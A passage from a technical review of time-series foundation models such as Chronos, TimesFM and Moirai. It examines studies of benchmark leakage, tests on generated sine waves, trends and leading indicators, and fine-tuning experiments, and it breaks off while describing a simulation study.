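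The Paderborn researchers tested whether the effect survives when the correlated series are a tiny part of the corpus. They trained a small transformer from scratch on each of two versions of a 484-series collection. Seven of the series were share indices such as the DAX and the FTSE 100, and the rest were unrelated to finance. The index data stopped in December 2019 in one version but ran to December 2020 in the other, which therefore included the Covid crash. The total amount of data was almost the same in both. Each model then forecast the 2020 values of the S&P 500, an American index that was in neither version. The researchers repeated the procedure with ten random seeds.

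Up to the start of May 2020, the model whose training included the later data had an average error of 190, against 217 for the other. Its error was lower in eight of the ten runs, and the improvement averaged 11.6% across all ten. Over the rest of the year the average errors were almost identical, at 108.7 and 108.3. The leaked data made up less than 1% of the training values. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues argue that large foundation models are likely to be more susceptible to leakage because they can memorise more.

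The evidence for an effect of this size is weaker than the average suggests. The ten published pairs of errors give a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 23% for the mean improvement, and this reflects only the randomness of training, since there was one crash and one test series. In the later months, when the averages matched, single runs of the model trained with the later data ranged from 36% better to 61% worse. The experiment also doesn't establish what that model learned. The earlier index data began in 2015 and contained no comparable crash, so the other model may never have learned what a crash looks like. Training on the crash of 2008 might have helped it too, and that would count as legitimate generalisation. The experiment also used a small transformer rather than a released foundation model.

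### Moirai with and without the overlapping data

Aksu and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of overlap on a real foundation model, Moirai, when they built GIFT-Eval. The original Moirai's training data overlapped with several GIFT-Eval datasets and, according to Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, included some of the test data. Aksu and colleagues trained the same architecture again on GIFT-Eval's separate pretraining collection and compared the two versions at three sizes.

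The gap was widest on five-minute traffic readings from Seattle. At the medium horizon, the original large model had a CRPS of 0.31 relative to seasonal naive, while the retrained one had 0.65. On restaurant and shop sales data, the two versions scored nearly the same. On the daily version of another traffic dataset, M_DENSE, the original Moirai was slightly worse than the retrained one at all three sizes.

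Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues summarise these results with averages of the mean absolute percentage error, which expresses each forecast error as a percentage of the actual value. Relative to seasonal naive, the original version's error was 8 percentage points lower at short horizons, 15 at medium and 29 at long. The advantage averaged 4 points for the small model and 34 for the large one, so they conclude that larger models gain more from leakage.

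These averages make the pattern look more regular than it was. They cover only the four pairs of dataset and frequency with results at all three horizons. On the other five pairs, which have only a short horizon, the two versions are level on average. One result also has a large effect on the averages. On hourly M_DENSE data at the long horizon, the original large model scored 0.49 and the retrained one 1.69, worse than seasonal naive. But the retrained medium-sized model, which also had no overlap, scored 0.61, so most of the gap comes from the retrained large model failing on this dataset for some reason other than the lack of overlap. The published results also repeat some M_DENSE figures in the rows for hourly Seattle traffic, although removing the repeats changes the averages by at most about two points.

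Retraining also changed the rest of the corpus, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the overlap, and Aksu and colleagues give no intervals. Still, the Seattle gap is too large and too consistent across horizons to dismiss. Overlap with a benchmark can greatly lower a model's error on at least some data, but this comparison cannot show whether the model learned a series' general pattern or memorised the test values.

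### Rain gauges inside and outside the Chronos corpus

The natural way to measure direct leakage is to compare a model's error on data it trained on with its error on data it cannot have seen. Only data recorded after training are certain to be unseen, and they may be easier or harder to forecast for reasons unrelated to leakage. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, avoided this problem by using American rain gauges.

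The Chronos corpus contains daily rainfall from the US Historical Climatology Network, a selection of long-running weather stations. Thousands of other gauges report to the same national archive but are not in the corpus. Yang and colleagues took 299 windows from gauges in the corpus and 300 from gauges outside it, all from 2010 to 2014. Each window had 512 days of context and a 64-day horizon. The typical outside gauge was 39 km from the nearest one in the corpus, close enough to record many of the same storms.

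They converted the units and matched every daily value in the inside windows against the released Chronos training files, rather than relying on the corpus's list of datasets. They discarded the one window that had a gap. Rainfall suits such a check better than economic figures, which agencies often revise after publication. For the outside gauges, they could confirm only that the corpus listed no such dataset.

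#### A check that uses no model

Gauges in the corpus might differ from the others in ways that affect any forecaster. Before running a model, Yang and colleagues calculated simple properties of each window, such as the share of dry days and how strongly one day's rain resembled the next day's. For each property, they then calculated the probability that a random window from one group has a higher value than a random window from the other. A probability of 0.5 means the property does not separate the groups, and they had set 0.60 as the limit in advance.

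The inside and outside gauges passed, at 0.535. A third group, recorded at the outside gauges from June 2024 onwards, narrowly failed against both, at 0.602 and 0.607. The newer rainfall had a different pattern, and the 46-million-parameter Chronos model forecast it more accurately. This difference in accuracy was about twice as large as the one between the inside and outside gauges, so a simple comparison of leaked data with new data would mostly have measured a change in the weather.

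#### Why MASE was no use

Yang and colleagues had also intended to use MASE, but it barely depended on the model. No rain fell on about 73% of days, so the median forecast was zero on most days whatever the model's size, and the absolute error on those days was the amount of rain that fell. A forecaster that always predicted no rain would have had an average MASE of 0.6398, exactly the same as the 46-million-parameter model. Each larger Chronos model had the same MASE as the smallest on more than 97% of windows. Weighted quantile loss also differed little between models. If Yang and colleagues had relied on these scores, they would have found no sign of leakage even if Chronos had memorised a good deal.

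They therefore used token cross-entropy, the penalty Chronos minimises in training. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct bin, summed over the 64 days and an end marker, with the true earlier values supplied at each step. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. Because it depends on the whole predicted distribution, it can reflect the probability a model gave to a storm even when its median forecast is zero. They explain the choice well, but making it after seeing MASE fail is a weakness in the design.

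#### The adjustment for difficulty and the bound

Chronos had higher cross-entropy on the inside gauges than on the outside ones at all four model sizes. The 46-million-parameter model, for example, averaged 139.7 nats on the inside gauges and 134.7 on the outside ones. If Chronos had benefited from training on the inside gauges, its cross-entropy should have been lower there.

Part of the difference came from the rain itself. Yang and colleagues measured each window's difficulty as

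$$d=\frac{\text{average daily rain over the horizon}}{\text{average day-to-day change in the context}},$$

which is the MASE of a forecast of no rain. It was about 5% higher for the inside gauges. They then fitted the regression

$$\text{CE}=\alpha+\beta\,I+\gamma\,d+\varepsilon,$$

where CE is the cross-entropy of a window, $I$ is 1 for a gauge in the corpus and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ is the part left unexplained. The coefficient $\beta$ is the gap between two windows of equal difficulty, one inside the corpus and one outside. A benefit from leakage would make it negative.

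For the 46-million-parameter model, $\beta$ was +3.15 nats, with a 95% interval from −6.46 to +12.89. The data are therefore compatible with a benefit of up to 6.46 nats, or 4.8% of the outside average. Across the four model sizes, this limit is between 4.8% and 5.2%, or between 5.2% and 5.7% after allowing for neighbouring gauges recording the same storms. A benefit of 4.8% would mean that Chronos gave the observed values about 10% more probability than it would have without training on them.

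The bound depends on the adjustment, which assumes that cross-entropy rises linearly with $d$, that the groups overlap in difficulty and that nothing else important separates them. With three other definitions of difficulty, the bound was lower, between 0.8% and 3.3%. Yang and colleagues also ran five models from the Moirai, TimesFM and Lag-Llama families, whose published corpora do not list these gauges. All five also did worse on the inside gauges, so training on those gauges does not explain the direction of the gap. Using these models as the comparison, with no adjustment for difficulty, gave a bound of 5.8%.

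The study had an 80% chance of detecting a true gap only if that gap was at least 11.5%, so the upper limit of about 5% is not the smallest effect it could reliably detect. The limit is below 11.5% only because the measured gap was in the opposite direction to the one leakage would produce.

### How many exposures a model needs

To find out why the benefit was so small, Yang and colleagues created leakage on purpose. They built a new training set from other stations' rain records and planted 180 windows in it, each between 1 and 32 times. Some were exact copies, some were near-duplicates with a correlation of 0.99, and the rest were blends with a second series, similar to the mixtures in Chronos's training data. They then trained six released models on this set for ten passes, so each planted window appeared between 10 and 320 times in a model's training.

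Training on rain data improves a model's forecasts of all rain, so Yang and colleagues counted a planted window as memorised only if its forecast improved more than those of 95% of 400 control windows that they had never planted. They called a dose (a number of exposures) detectable if at least four of its ten windows counted as memorised, or if the ten windows' average improvement was clearly above that of the controls. The table gives the smallest detectable dose.

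| Model | Exact copies | Near-duplicates | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos, 46M | 20 | none | none |
| Chronos, 709M | 20 | none | none |
| TimesFM 1.0, 200M | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| TimesFM 2.0, 500M | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Lag-Llama | 80 | none | 10 only |
| Moirai, small | none | none | none |

The single Lag-Llama result for blends did not recur at any higher dose, so it may well be due to chance. In a second run that scored the windows after every pass, exact copies became detectable after 8 exposures in the larger Chronos model and after 9 in the smaller TimesFM model. The thresholds for exact copies therefore range from 8 to 80 exposures, except in Moirai, which showed no memorisation even at 320.

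Chronos received far smaller doses than these in pretraining. From the published training procedure, Yang and colleagues estimate that each day of a gauge's record appeared in about 1.2 unmixed training samples and about six blended ones. Most of those samples only partly overlapped a given test window. The chance that a whole 576-day window appeared in pretraining exactly as it did in the planted experiment was about 1 in 550.

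The exposure thresholds from the planted data are probably too low for real pretraining, because the planted material made up 19% of the small training set and the models were trained on it last, with no later data to overwrite it. But the test was not sensitive enough to rule out some memory after one exposure. With only ten windows, up to 45% of them could have stood out in the larger Chronos model without the study reliably detecting it. Yang and colleagues cite work on language models in which a single copy of a test set in the training data measurably improved the score.

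TimesFM is more concerning. It picked up exact copies sooner than most of the others, and it was the only family that clearly benefited from both near-duplicates and blends. According to its published training schedule, it also made several passes over its corpus, whereas Chronos was trained on each day of rain about once. The Wikipedia page views in its corpus may add to the risk, since views of articles about the same event often rise and fall together.

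### Scores before and after a cutoff date

A simpler check compares a model's error before and after the date its training data end. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, did this with TimesX, a benchmark that pairs series with written information such as news events. They used 120 weekly series of Google searches and split the test period at June 2024, the knowledge cutoff of two language models, Gemini-2.0-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Each forecast covered 12 weeks.

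After the cutoff, Gemini's error rose by about 15% and DeepSeek's by 12%, while TimesFM-2.5's rose by only 1.8% and Moirai-2.0's by 0.7%. All four models forecast the same series, so if searches had become harder to predict, the errors of the two time-series models should have risen by similar amounts. The most likely explanation is that the language models had been trained on text about events in the earlier period.

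The result is weaker evidence about the time-series models themselves, because June 2024 was not their cutoff. Liu and colleagues state that neither had trained on data from either test period, so they served as controls, with no leaked values to raise their scores in either period. Their stable scores show that they forecast newer searches about as well as older ones. Three of the five researchers had also worked on the first TimesFM, whose corpus included earlier Google search trends. Testing on later dates does not remove a model's familiarity with that kind of series, as *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) reports.

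### Why the estimates differ

The halved error on Seattle traffic is compatible with the limit of about 5% on rainfall. Traffic at a road sensor follows much the same pattern each day and week, so a model trained on that sensor's data may gain from having learned the pattern as well as from any memorised test values. Rainfall two months ahead has no such pattern, so only memorising the actual storms would help, and Chronos had little opportunity to do that.

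The same distinction may help to explain why Moirai gained so much from overlap in one study and memorised nothing in the other. Knowing a series' general patterns could have helped it in Aksu and colleagues' comparison, while the planted copies tested only memory of exact windows. Model size matters too, since the largest gaps in the retraining study came from the large Moirai model. Yang and colleagues could test only the small one because the large one did not train stably.

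The rainfall limit is also consistent with the 12% gain on the S&P 500. In the share-price experiment, the comparison model was trained on no data from 2020. In the rainfall study, even the gauges outside the training corpus had neighbours in it that recorded many of the same storms, with a typical correlation of 0.63. Any benefit from those neighbours applied to both groups of gauges and largely cancelled out. The limit covers only the extra advantage of training on a gauge's own record, for one model family and one variable.

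Even a small benefit from overlap could change the order at the top of the leaderboards, where TimesFM-3 trails Timestral by 1.4% on GIFT-Eval. Both models beat seasonal naive by a third, and the benefit would have to be much larger, across most tasks, to account for that. Only the Seattle data show a benefit that large, and they are a small part of the benchmark.

Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues propose a temporal hold-out that begins after the latest training cutoff of any model in the comparison, which would remove both direct and indirect leakage. Such a test also needs a good baseline on the same windows, as the newer rain records show. A model's error can fall just because the weather has become easier to forecast, but a classical method forecasting the same weeks would benefit too.

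## Sine waves, trends and leading indicators: tests on simple generated series

Generated series rule out direct leakage, though a model may have trained on similar ones. The formula behind each series also gives the best possible forecast, so testers can tell whether a poor score is due to the model or to a series that is hard to predict. Errors on simple patterns are also easier to explain than errors on traffic or sales data.

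### Sums of sine waves

*Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models on Noisy Periodic Time Series* (Datta Gupta, 2025) tested early foundation models on sums of 1 to 20 sine waves with added random noise. In one set of series, the frequencies were harmonics, which are whole multiples of the lowest frequency, such as 3, 6 and 9 cycles per second. Their sum repeats with every cycle of the slowest wave. In the other set, the frequencies were arbitrary fractions. Each set had 5,040 series, covering every combination of seven wave counts, 20 random draws, six noise levels and six sampling rates. The variance of the noise ranged from 0.1% to 63% of the variance of the waves. Each model received 512 values and forecast the next 64.

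Two statistical methods served as baselines for the foundation models. The first was a linear autoregression, fitted to each context, which forecasts each value as a weighted sum of earlier ones. The second used a Fourier transform to split the context into sine waves, dropped the weak ones and extended the rest forward. The table gives the median squared error.

| Method | Harmonics | Arbitrary frequencies |
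|---|---|---|
| Linear autoregression | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| Chronos, base | 2.18 | 14.55 |
| Chronos, small | 2.21 | 16.14 |
| TimesFM | 12.99 | 19.80 |
| Fourier transform | 15.44 | 19.62 |
| Moirai, base | 21.09 | 27.83 |
| Lag-Llama | 21.13 | 27.61 |

Chronos was close behind the autoregression on harmonics and beat it at the highest sampling rates, where the autoregression overfitted. With arbitrary frequencies, Chronos's median error was six times the autoregression's. TimesFM's average error there was 33.3, slightly lower than Chronos's 35.0, but the autoregression's was much lower at 13.3.

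Datta Gupta attributes the difference to the length of the repeating pattern. For example, the sum of two waves with frequencies of 31/97 and 43/101 cycles per second repeats only when both have completed a whole number of cycles, which first happens after 97 × 101 = 9,797 seconds. At the lowest sampling rate in the study, 512 values of this series cover 573 seconds, less than 6% of the shared period, and at the highest they cover 60 seconds. The typical series in the arbitrary set took about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to repeat. In the harmonic set, by contrast, the longest pattern took 400 values, so every context held at least one full cycle for a model to copy.

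### Why autoregression suits this test

However, a forecaster does not need a full cycle. In the example's 60 seconds, the slower wave completes 19 cycles and the faster one 25, and a short formula can continue both exactly.

Start with a single wave that advances by an angle $\omega$ at each step. The identity $\sin(\theta+\omega)+\sin(\theta-\omega)=2\cos\omega\,\sin\theta$ means that any value of the wave follows from the two before it:

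$$x_t=2\cos(\omega)\,x_{t-1}-x_{t-2}.$$

Now write $B$ for a shift back by one step, so that $Bx_t=x_{t-1}$. The formula becomes $(1-2\cos(\omega)B+B^2)\,x_t=0$, so the expression in brackets turns its own wave into zero. For a sum of $N$ waves, apply one such expression for each wave in turn. The order makes no difference, every wave meets the expression that removes it, and so

$$\prod_{n=1}^{N}\left(1-2\cos(\omega_n)B+B^2\right)x_t=0.$$

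Multiplied out, this product contains no power of $B$ above $2N$. A sum of $N$ noise-free sine waves therefore obeys a linear recurrence of order $2N$, in which each value is a fixed weighted sum of the previous $2N$. If someone samples the two waves of the example once a second, the recurrence is

$$x_t=-2.633\,x_{t-1}-3.513\,x_{t-2}-2.633\,x_{t-3}-x_{t-4}.$$

Each value is a weighted sum of the previous four, although the pattern takes 9,797 steps to repeat. Eight consecutive values are enough to work out the four weights. An autoregression fits this kind of equation, so the test favours it by construction. With noise, the relation is no longer exact, because the weights apply to the clean values and the method has only noisy ones, but a longer autoregression can average out much of the noise.

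The harmonic series obey such a recurrence too, but they can also be forecast by repeating the last cycle, which probably explains why Chronos kept up on them. The result for arbitrary frequencies is still a weakness, since the context held all the information needed for a good forecast. It matters most for series like tides, which combine many unrelated astronomical cycles. It matters less for hourly sales or electricity demand, which mostly follow daily and weekly cycles, because the daily cycle is a harmonic of the weekly one.

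Theory offers some support for the idea that transformers are at a disadvantage here. In *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied noisy autoregressive series and a simplified transformer with linear attention. Attention is the operation that combines information from different positions. They proved that one layer of this transformer always has a higher expected squared error than the best linear forecast, by an amount that shrinks no faster than one over the length of the context. No method can beat the right linear forecast on such data, so the new finding is that the transformer never quite matches it. However, released models have many layers and a more flexible kind of attention, and the proof assumes that the effect of any shock dies away, which is not true of a pure sine wave.

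Newer models handle single sine waves well, though this is a far easier task than forecasting a sum of 20 waves. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes, 2026) tested Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 on one slightly noisy sine wave, using 200 values as input and the next 200 as the forecast target. The tests covered wavelengths from 5 to 100 steps, with 50 noise draws per wavelength, and both models kept the right wavelength every time.

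The same models had more trouble with a zigzag that rises by one at each step for a fixed number of steps and then falls for as many. Chronos-2 lost the pattern once each leg lasted 50 steps, and TimesFM-2.5 lost it at 25. A shortage of repeats cannot be the whole explanation, because the context contained two full 100-step cycles of the zigzag with 50-step legs, as many as for the longest sine wave. Jander and colleagues suspect that the training corpora contain many trends and daily cycles but few abrupt reversals. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and the paper they consulted about TimesFM describes the first version's corpus.

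### From waves to one home's electricity

Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025), in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, tested models first on composite waves and then on real data. They generated two datasets of harmonic waves, chosen to resemble the data such models train on, and two with randomly chosen frequencies. The models were TimesFM-2.0, TiRex and TimeGPT, a commercial model accessed over the internet. With 512 values of context and a horizon of 128, TimesFM had mean absolute errors of 0.13 and 0.15 on the harmonic datasets and 1.13 and 0.89 on the others. TiRex's errors rose similarly.

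At a horizon of 512 the ranking reversed. TimeGPT had by far the largest error of the three on the first harmonic dataset, 1.09 against 0.34 for TimesFM, but the smallest on both irregular datasets, with 2.29 against 3.5 for TimesFM on the first. The study does not scale the errors by wave amplitude or include a simple baseline, so some of the gap in error between regular and irregular waves may come from differences in amplitude.

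The real data, which the researchers had not published before, were the daily electricity use of a single home in 2023 and 2024. The task was to forecast the next 128 days from 128 days of context. Zero-shot, TimesFM had a mean absolute error of 4.63, TiRex 3.78 and TimeGPT 6.91. Fine-tuning TimesFM, by continuing its training on data from this home, reduced its error to 4.49. SAMFormer, which the researchers trained from scratch on the same data, averaged 4.28 over five runs. It has fewer than 50,000 parameters, compared with 500 million for TimesFM.

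Karaouli and colleagues conclude that zero-shot performance depends on the pretraining data, and that it is strong on familiar waves and weak on one household's electricity use. Their experiments are consistent with this but do not establish it. The errors of 0.13 on a generated wave and 4.63 on electricity use are in different units, so we cannot compare them directly. A home's consumption four months ahead may also be hard to forecast by any method, and we cannot judge how hard without a seasonal naive score. The comparison with SAMFormer is more useful because it uses the same data. It suggests that fine-tuning a very large model may gain little over training a tiny one. But if all these scores come from the same test days, TiRex beat both the fine-tuned model and SAMFormer without any training on the home's data.

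### Twenty-eight patterns, fifteen of them random

SimpleTimeBench covers a much wider range of patterns. Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built it at the Canadian company Layer 6 AI and used it to test Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto in *Foundations without Fundamentals*. The benchmark has 28 patterns with 1,024 series each. For each series, the model receives 208 values as context and forecasts the next 48.

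Thirteen of the patterns follow a rule that a forecaster could in principle continue, such as a straight line, exponential growth, a square wave or a sine wave with growing swings. The other fifteen are random. Nine of these consist of independent draws, for example from a normal distribution. In the other six, the values are related over time, as in a random walk, where each value is the previous one plus a random step.

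On random patterns, the models' forecasts were almost as good as any could be. The best forecast for independent normal noise is the average of the distribution, and Chronos-2's error was 1.00 times that of forecasting the historical average. The best forecast for a random walk is the last value. Chronos-2's error was 1.02 times that of repeating the last value, Moirai's 1.07 times and Toto's 1.09 times. A skill score against these baselines would be zero or slightly negative, which looks poor unless the reader knows that almost no improvement on them is possible.

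Jander and colleagues also generated series in which each value keeps a fixed share of the previous one and adds fresh noise. Both models returned nearly flat lines. The researchers measured more persistence in these lines than in the original series, called this a bias and advised against using either model for such data. But if the share is 0.6, only 8% of any deviation is left after five steps, so the best single forecast is almost flat and does not reproduce the noise.

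### The pull towards the mean

Ghoroghchian and colleagues counted how often forecasts of the predictable patterns erred toward the historical mean. An unbiased model would do so half the time, but Chronos-2 did so 69% of the time, Toto 66% and Moirai 80%.

This measure counts misses regardless of their size. On straight lines, Chronos-2 fell short of the true value 98% of the time, but its average error was only 1% of the error from forecasting the historical mean, so a user would hardly notice. Exponential growth was a more serious problem, with an error 24% of that from forecasting the historical mean and 37% of that from repeating the last value. Chronos-2 did forecast growth, but the true series moved 1.9 times as far per step as the forecast.

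Its worst result on a predictable pattern was for a chirp, a wave whose frequency rises steadily. Its error there was 6% larger than that of forecasting the historical mean.

Cherif (2026), in *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win*, measured the weak growth more directly with the small version of Chronos-Bolt. The model forecast 24 steps of series that combined a known trend with a seasonal pattern and noise. Cherif then divided the slope of the forecast by the true slope, so a ratio of 1 means a correct trend and 0 means a flat line.

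| True trend | Chronos-Bolt | Exponential smoothing | Theta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.80 | 1.02 | 0.66 |
| Exponential | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Rising, then levelling off | 0.49 | 1.34 | 1.16 |

Chronos-Bolt followed a straight trend better than Theta did, but it captured barely a third of the growth in an exponential one. Cherif points out that Chronos's developers had noticed this weakness in 2024. When a trend was levelling off, Chronos-Bolt still underestimated the rise, while exponential smoothing overestimated it.

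The same caution can be an advantage on real data. Cherif tested the methods on 36 public series, split by the strength of their trends. In the weakly trended half, Chronos-Bolt had an average MASE of 0.98 and exponential smoothing 1.67. Much of that gap comes from two datasets on which exponential smoothing failed badly, but Theta also did worse than Chronos-Bolt, at 1.18. In the strongly trended half, Chronos-Bolt scored 1.39 and exponential smoothing 1.64, a difference that could be due to chance. Exponential smoothing did better on some of the steadiest trends, including monthly milk production, where it scored 0.46 and Chronos-Bolt 0.74.

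Exponential growth rarely lasts in real series, and the start of an S-shaped curve looks exponential. It may therefore be reasonable for a model trained on real data to forecast that growth will slow. That forecast is wrong for a series that stays exponential, but it would often be right for sales of a new product.

### Design choices that may cause these biases

*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) traces several such tendencies to how developers build the models. Yu, Maddix and colleagues, some of them members of the Chronos team, mainly compared the original Chronos with Chronos-Bolt, which uses patches instead of bins and a different training penalty.

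The training loss affects how strongly forecasts are pulled towards the mean. Suppose a series jumps between 0 and 1 at random. A model trained to minimise squared error, as the first TimesFM was, does best by forecasting 0.5. Chronos-Bolt trains on quantile loss, which favours the median, and here any value between 0 and 1 is a median. The original Chronos assigns a probability to each bin of values, so its forecasts can settle on 0 or on 1. When the series switched between the two values in a regular pattern, all three models followed it. Forecasts are drawn towards a middle value only when the model is uncertain. This effect could still explain weak growth in forecasts of a noise-free exponential, if the training data have left the model unsure whether growth will continue.

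Patch size affects which frequencies a model picks up. Yu and colleagues trained two versions of Chronos-Bolt, one with patches of 1 value and one with patches of 16, and gave both the sum of a slow wave and a fast one. The version with larger patches forecast the slow wave but lost most of the fast one. The model places slow and fast patches in almost separate parts of its internal space and attends mainly to the slow ones. Losing the fast movements helps when they are noise, and the version with larger patches gave the better forecast for a slow sine wave under heavy noise.

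Chronos may have beaten TimesFM on Datta Gupta's harmonics partly because it processes one value at a time, whereas a TimesFM patch of 32 values contains 15 cycles of the fastest wave at the lowest sampling rate. But patches cannot explain the whole ranking, because Lag-Llama also processes one value at a time and did no better than Moirai, which uses patches.

The way a model represents its inputs also matters. Sorting values into bins makes close values easier for the network to distinguish. The original Chronos then focuses its attention on the earlier stretch that best matches the latest values and copies what came next. This works very well on a repeating wave. On a wave whose swings first grew and then shrank, Chronos matched the recent values to the growing part and forecast swings that grew again, while Chronos-Bolt's forecast was closer to the truth. Copying would also fail on sums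 of waves with arbitrary frequencies, where no earlier stretch matches exactly.

### A perfect leading indicator

A leading indicator is a series that moves before the one a user wants to forecast, as building permits move before construction. SimpleTimeBench includes an ideal case in which the model receives the target series and an exact copy of it running 48 steps ahead. The last 48 values of the copy are the next 48 values of the target, so a forecaster that copied them would make no error, even on random noise.

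Chronos-2 barely used the leading indicator. On random walks, its error went from 1.02 to 0.98 times that of repeating the last value. On normal noise, its error stayed at 1.00 times that of the historical mean. Moirai and Toto did much worse with the indicator than without it, and their errors on random walks rose to about five times that of repeating the last value. An unrelated second series raised their errors almost as much, so the problem seems to come from adding any second series.

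Random series are the right choice for this test. Without the indicator nobody could forecast them, so any improvement must come from using it.

Chronos-2 can use a second series when there is no delay between the two. Ghoroghchian and colleagues also gave it an unshifted copy of a random walk, including the values over the forecast horizon, and it reproduced those values almost perfectly. This case is easier because group attention, as Ansari and colleagues describe it, passes information between series only at the same point in time. To use a leading indicator, the model has to combine group attention with its other kind of attention, which moves information along each series. Its layers alternate between the two, so this is possible in principle.

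According to Ansari and colleagues, Chronos-2 learned everything it can do with several series at once from artificial data, which include series that respond to one another after a delay. The failure was therefore not due to a total lack of examples, though perhaps too few of them have a delay as long as 48 steps. The context is also short, with only 160 pairs of values to find the delay from.

Even without a delay, Chronos-2 does not always make full use of a second series. In *Investigating simple target-covariate relationships for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS* (Berthelier, Baranova and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the French utility EDF and their colleagues gave the true future of real hourly series as an extra input to Chronos-2 and to TabPFN-TS, which adapts a model trained on artificial tables of data. With a week of context and a one-day horizon, the extra input only cut Chronos-2's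 squared error on solar power from 0.127 to 0.089, while TabPFN-TS's error was almost zero. Longer contexts helped. On electricity, with eight weeks of context and a two-week horizon, the extra input cut Chronos-2's error from 0.204 to 0.009.

Chronos-2 failed to learn a simple formula. Berthelier and colleagues built a target from the square root of traffic, plus electricity use, minus the square of solar power, and gave the models all three series as inputs. With a week of context, adding these inputs raised Chronos-2's error from 0.186 to 0.200 but cut TabPFN-TS's from 0.361 to 0.001. In another experiment, Chronos-2 improved relative to TabPFN-TS as the target came to depend more on its own past.

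### What fine-tuning repaired

Ghoroghchian and colleagues fine-tuned Chronos-2 to find out whether its weaknesses came from its design or its training data. They generated 100,000 new series for each pattern and ran four separate experiments.

Chronos-2 can learn to forecast exponential growth. After it was trained on exponential series alone, its percentage error on them fell by more than half, and its forecasts grew at much closer to the right rate. This result shows that the scaling the model applies to its inputs before processing them does not hide exponential growth. When the model was trained on all four simple trends at once, its bias on exponentials shrank by 26% and it stayed accurate on the other three.

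Training Chronos-2 on leading indicators helped only partly. Its error relative to the simple baselines fell by about a quarter on the typical random pattern. On random walks, its error fell from 1.02 to 0.77 times that of a forecast that repeats the last value, although copying the indicator would have reduced it to zero. Validation error was still falling when training stopped, so a longer run might have done better.

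The last experiment trained the model on all the patterns together, but relative error on the typical pattern fell by only a little over 1%. The model still made little use of the leading indicator, even though this run was much longer and had almost stopped improving. Ghoroghchian and colleagues infer that the architecture may lack the capacity to hold all these skills at once. The evidence doesn't establish this, because they tried only one training recipe, with a single learning rate. The experiment does show that adding simple patterns to the training data doesn't easily fix these failures.

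### The Delaware River and a deliberate leak

Ghoroghchian and colleagues used the Delaware River to test a real leading indicator. Water that passes the gauge at Montague, New Jersey, reaches the one at Trenton, about 100 miles downstream, roughly 14 hours later. They forecast the hourly flow at Trenton 14 hours ahead, with and without the Montague readings, over the last fifth of a record from March to September 2024. They compared Chronos-2, run zero-shot, with DLinear, an 840-parameter linear model trained on the earlier part of the record.

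The second test used Nvidia's daily share price from 2020 to 2025, again with the last fifth for testing. The indicator was the share price 16 days ahead, and the forecast horizon was also 16 days. The researchers deliberately supplied the future prices to test whether a model uses the information it receives, not whether share prices can be forecast. The table gives the MASE, which is the average forecast error divided by the average change from one step to the next.

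| Test | Model | Without indicator | With indicator | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware River | DLinear | 8.82 | 6.69 | 24.1% |
| Delaware River | Chronos-2 | 7.16 | 6.74 | 5.9% |
| Nvidia | DLinear | 11.29 | 4.29 | 62.0% |
| Nvidia | Chronos-2 | 10.56 | 9.90 | 6.3% |

In the Nvidia test, Chronos-2's input contained the answer, but the model hardly used it. Even DLinear did much worse than simply copying the answer, which would have given zero error.

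On the river data, the indicator improved DLinear's forecasts far more than Chronos-2's, but Chronos-2 had started from a better forecast, so the two models ended with similar average errors. Chronos-2's final MASE was 0.7% worse than DLinear's, while its percentage error was slightly lower, at 5.88% against 6.07%. DLinear's main advantage was at the peaks. Its squared error, which gives more weight to large misses, was a quarter lower than Chronos-2's. That difference would matter to a flood warning service, but either model would suit someone who needs the typical hourly flow.

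Little of this shows up in benchmark averages, because few benchmark tasks contain such a strong indicator. On the GIFT-Eval datasets with several related series, forecasting those series together lowered Chronos-2's relative MASE from 0.81 to 0.77, while Moirai's stayed at 0.93. Ansari and colleagues report that group attention adds 4.1 points to Chronos-2's skill score on fev-bench.

They also report a much larger gain from a different input, weather records, when they used Chronos-2 to estimate river flow in 1,582 German catchments. The usual score in hydrology is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a forecast no better than the river's average flow. The median score was 0.15 from past flow alone and 0.68 with the weather added, compared with 0.90 for a group of neural networks trained on those catchments. Studies of this kind normally supply the weather for the same days as the flow, so the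 input is much more like the unshifted copy that Chronos-2 reproduced than like readings from a gauge 14 hours upstream.

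## Nine simulated processes, and whether the results carry over to real data

Most real series mix trend, seasonality and noise, and classical methods are strongest on such series. A fair comparison on them takes many examples, because a model can win on a few by luck. In 2024, Ansari and colleagues published forecasts of two kinds of autoregressive series. On one of them, the first Chronos beat even the forecast from the equation that had generated the data, which must have been luck.

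Ebrahim and colleagues, statisticians at Alexandria University, reduced the role of luck by generating 7,200 series for their September 2026 study of TimesFM-3. They simulated nine processes at four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 values), with 200 series for each of the 36 combinations. Every method forecast the next 12 values. They fixed the processes, methods, tests and five hypotheses in a protocol before producing any forecasts. The protocol is timestamped only 22 minutes before the first forecast, and they made it public a day later, so readers have to take the order on trust. None of the five hypotheses held up in full, which suggests that nobody rewrote them afterwards.

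### The nine processes

Six of the processes suit a classical method. Two fluctuate around a fixed average, a third does the same with noise that alternates between periods of low and high volatility, and a fourth drifts upwards. The other two are monthly series with a yearly cycle, one generated by exponential smoothing and one by seasonal ARIMA.

Seasonal ARIMA is easiest to follow through the change from the same month a year earlier, $w_t=x_t-x_{t-12}$. In this study the changes obey

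$$w_t=0.6\,w_{t-1}+0.5\,w_{t-12}-0.3\,w_{t-13}+\varepsilon_t,$$

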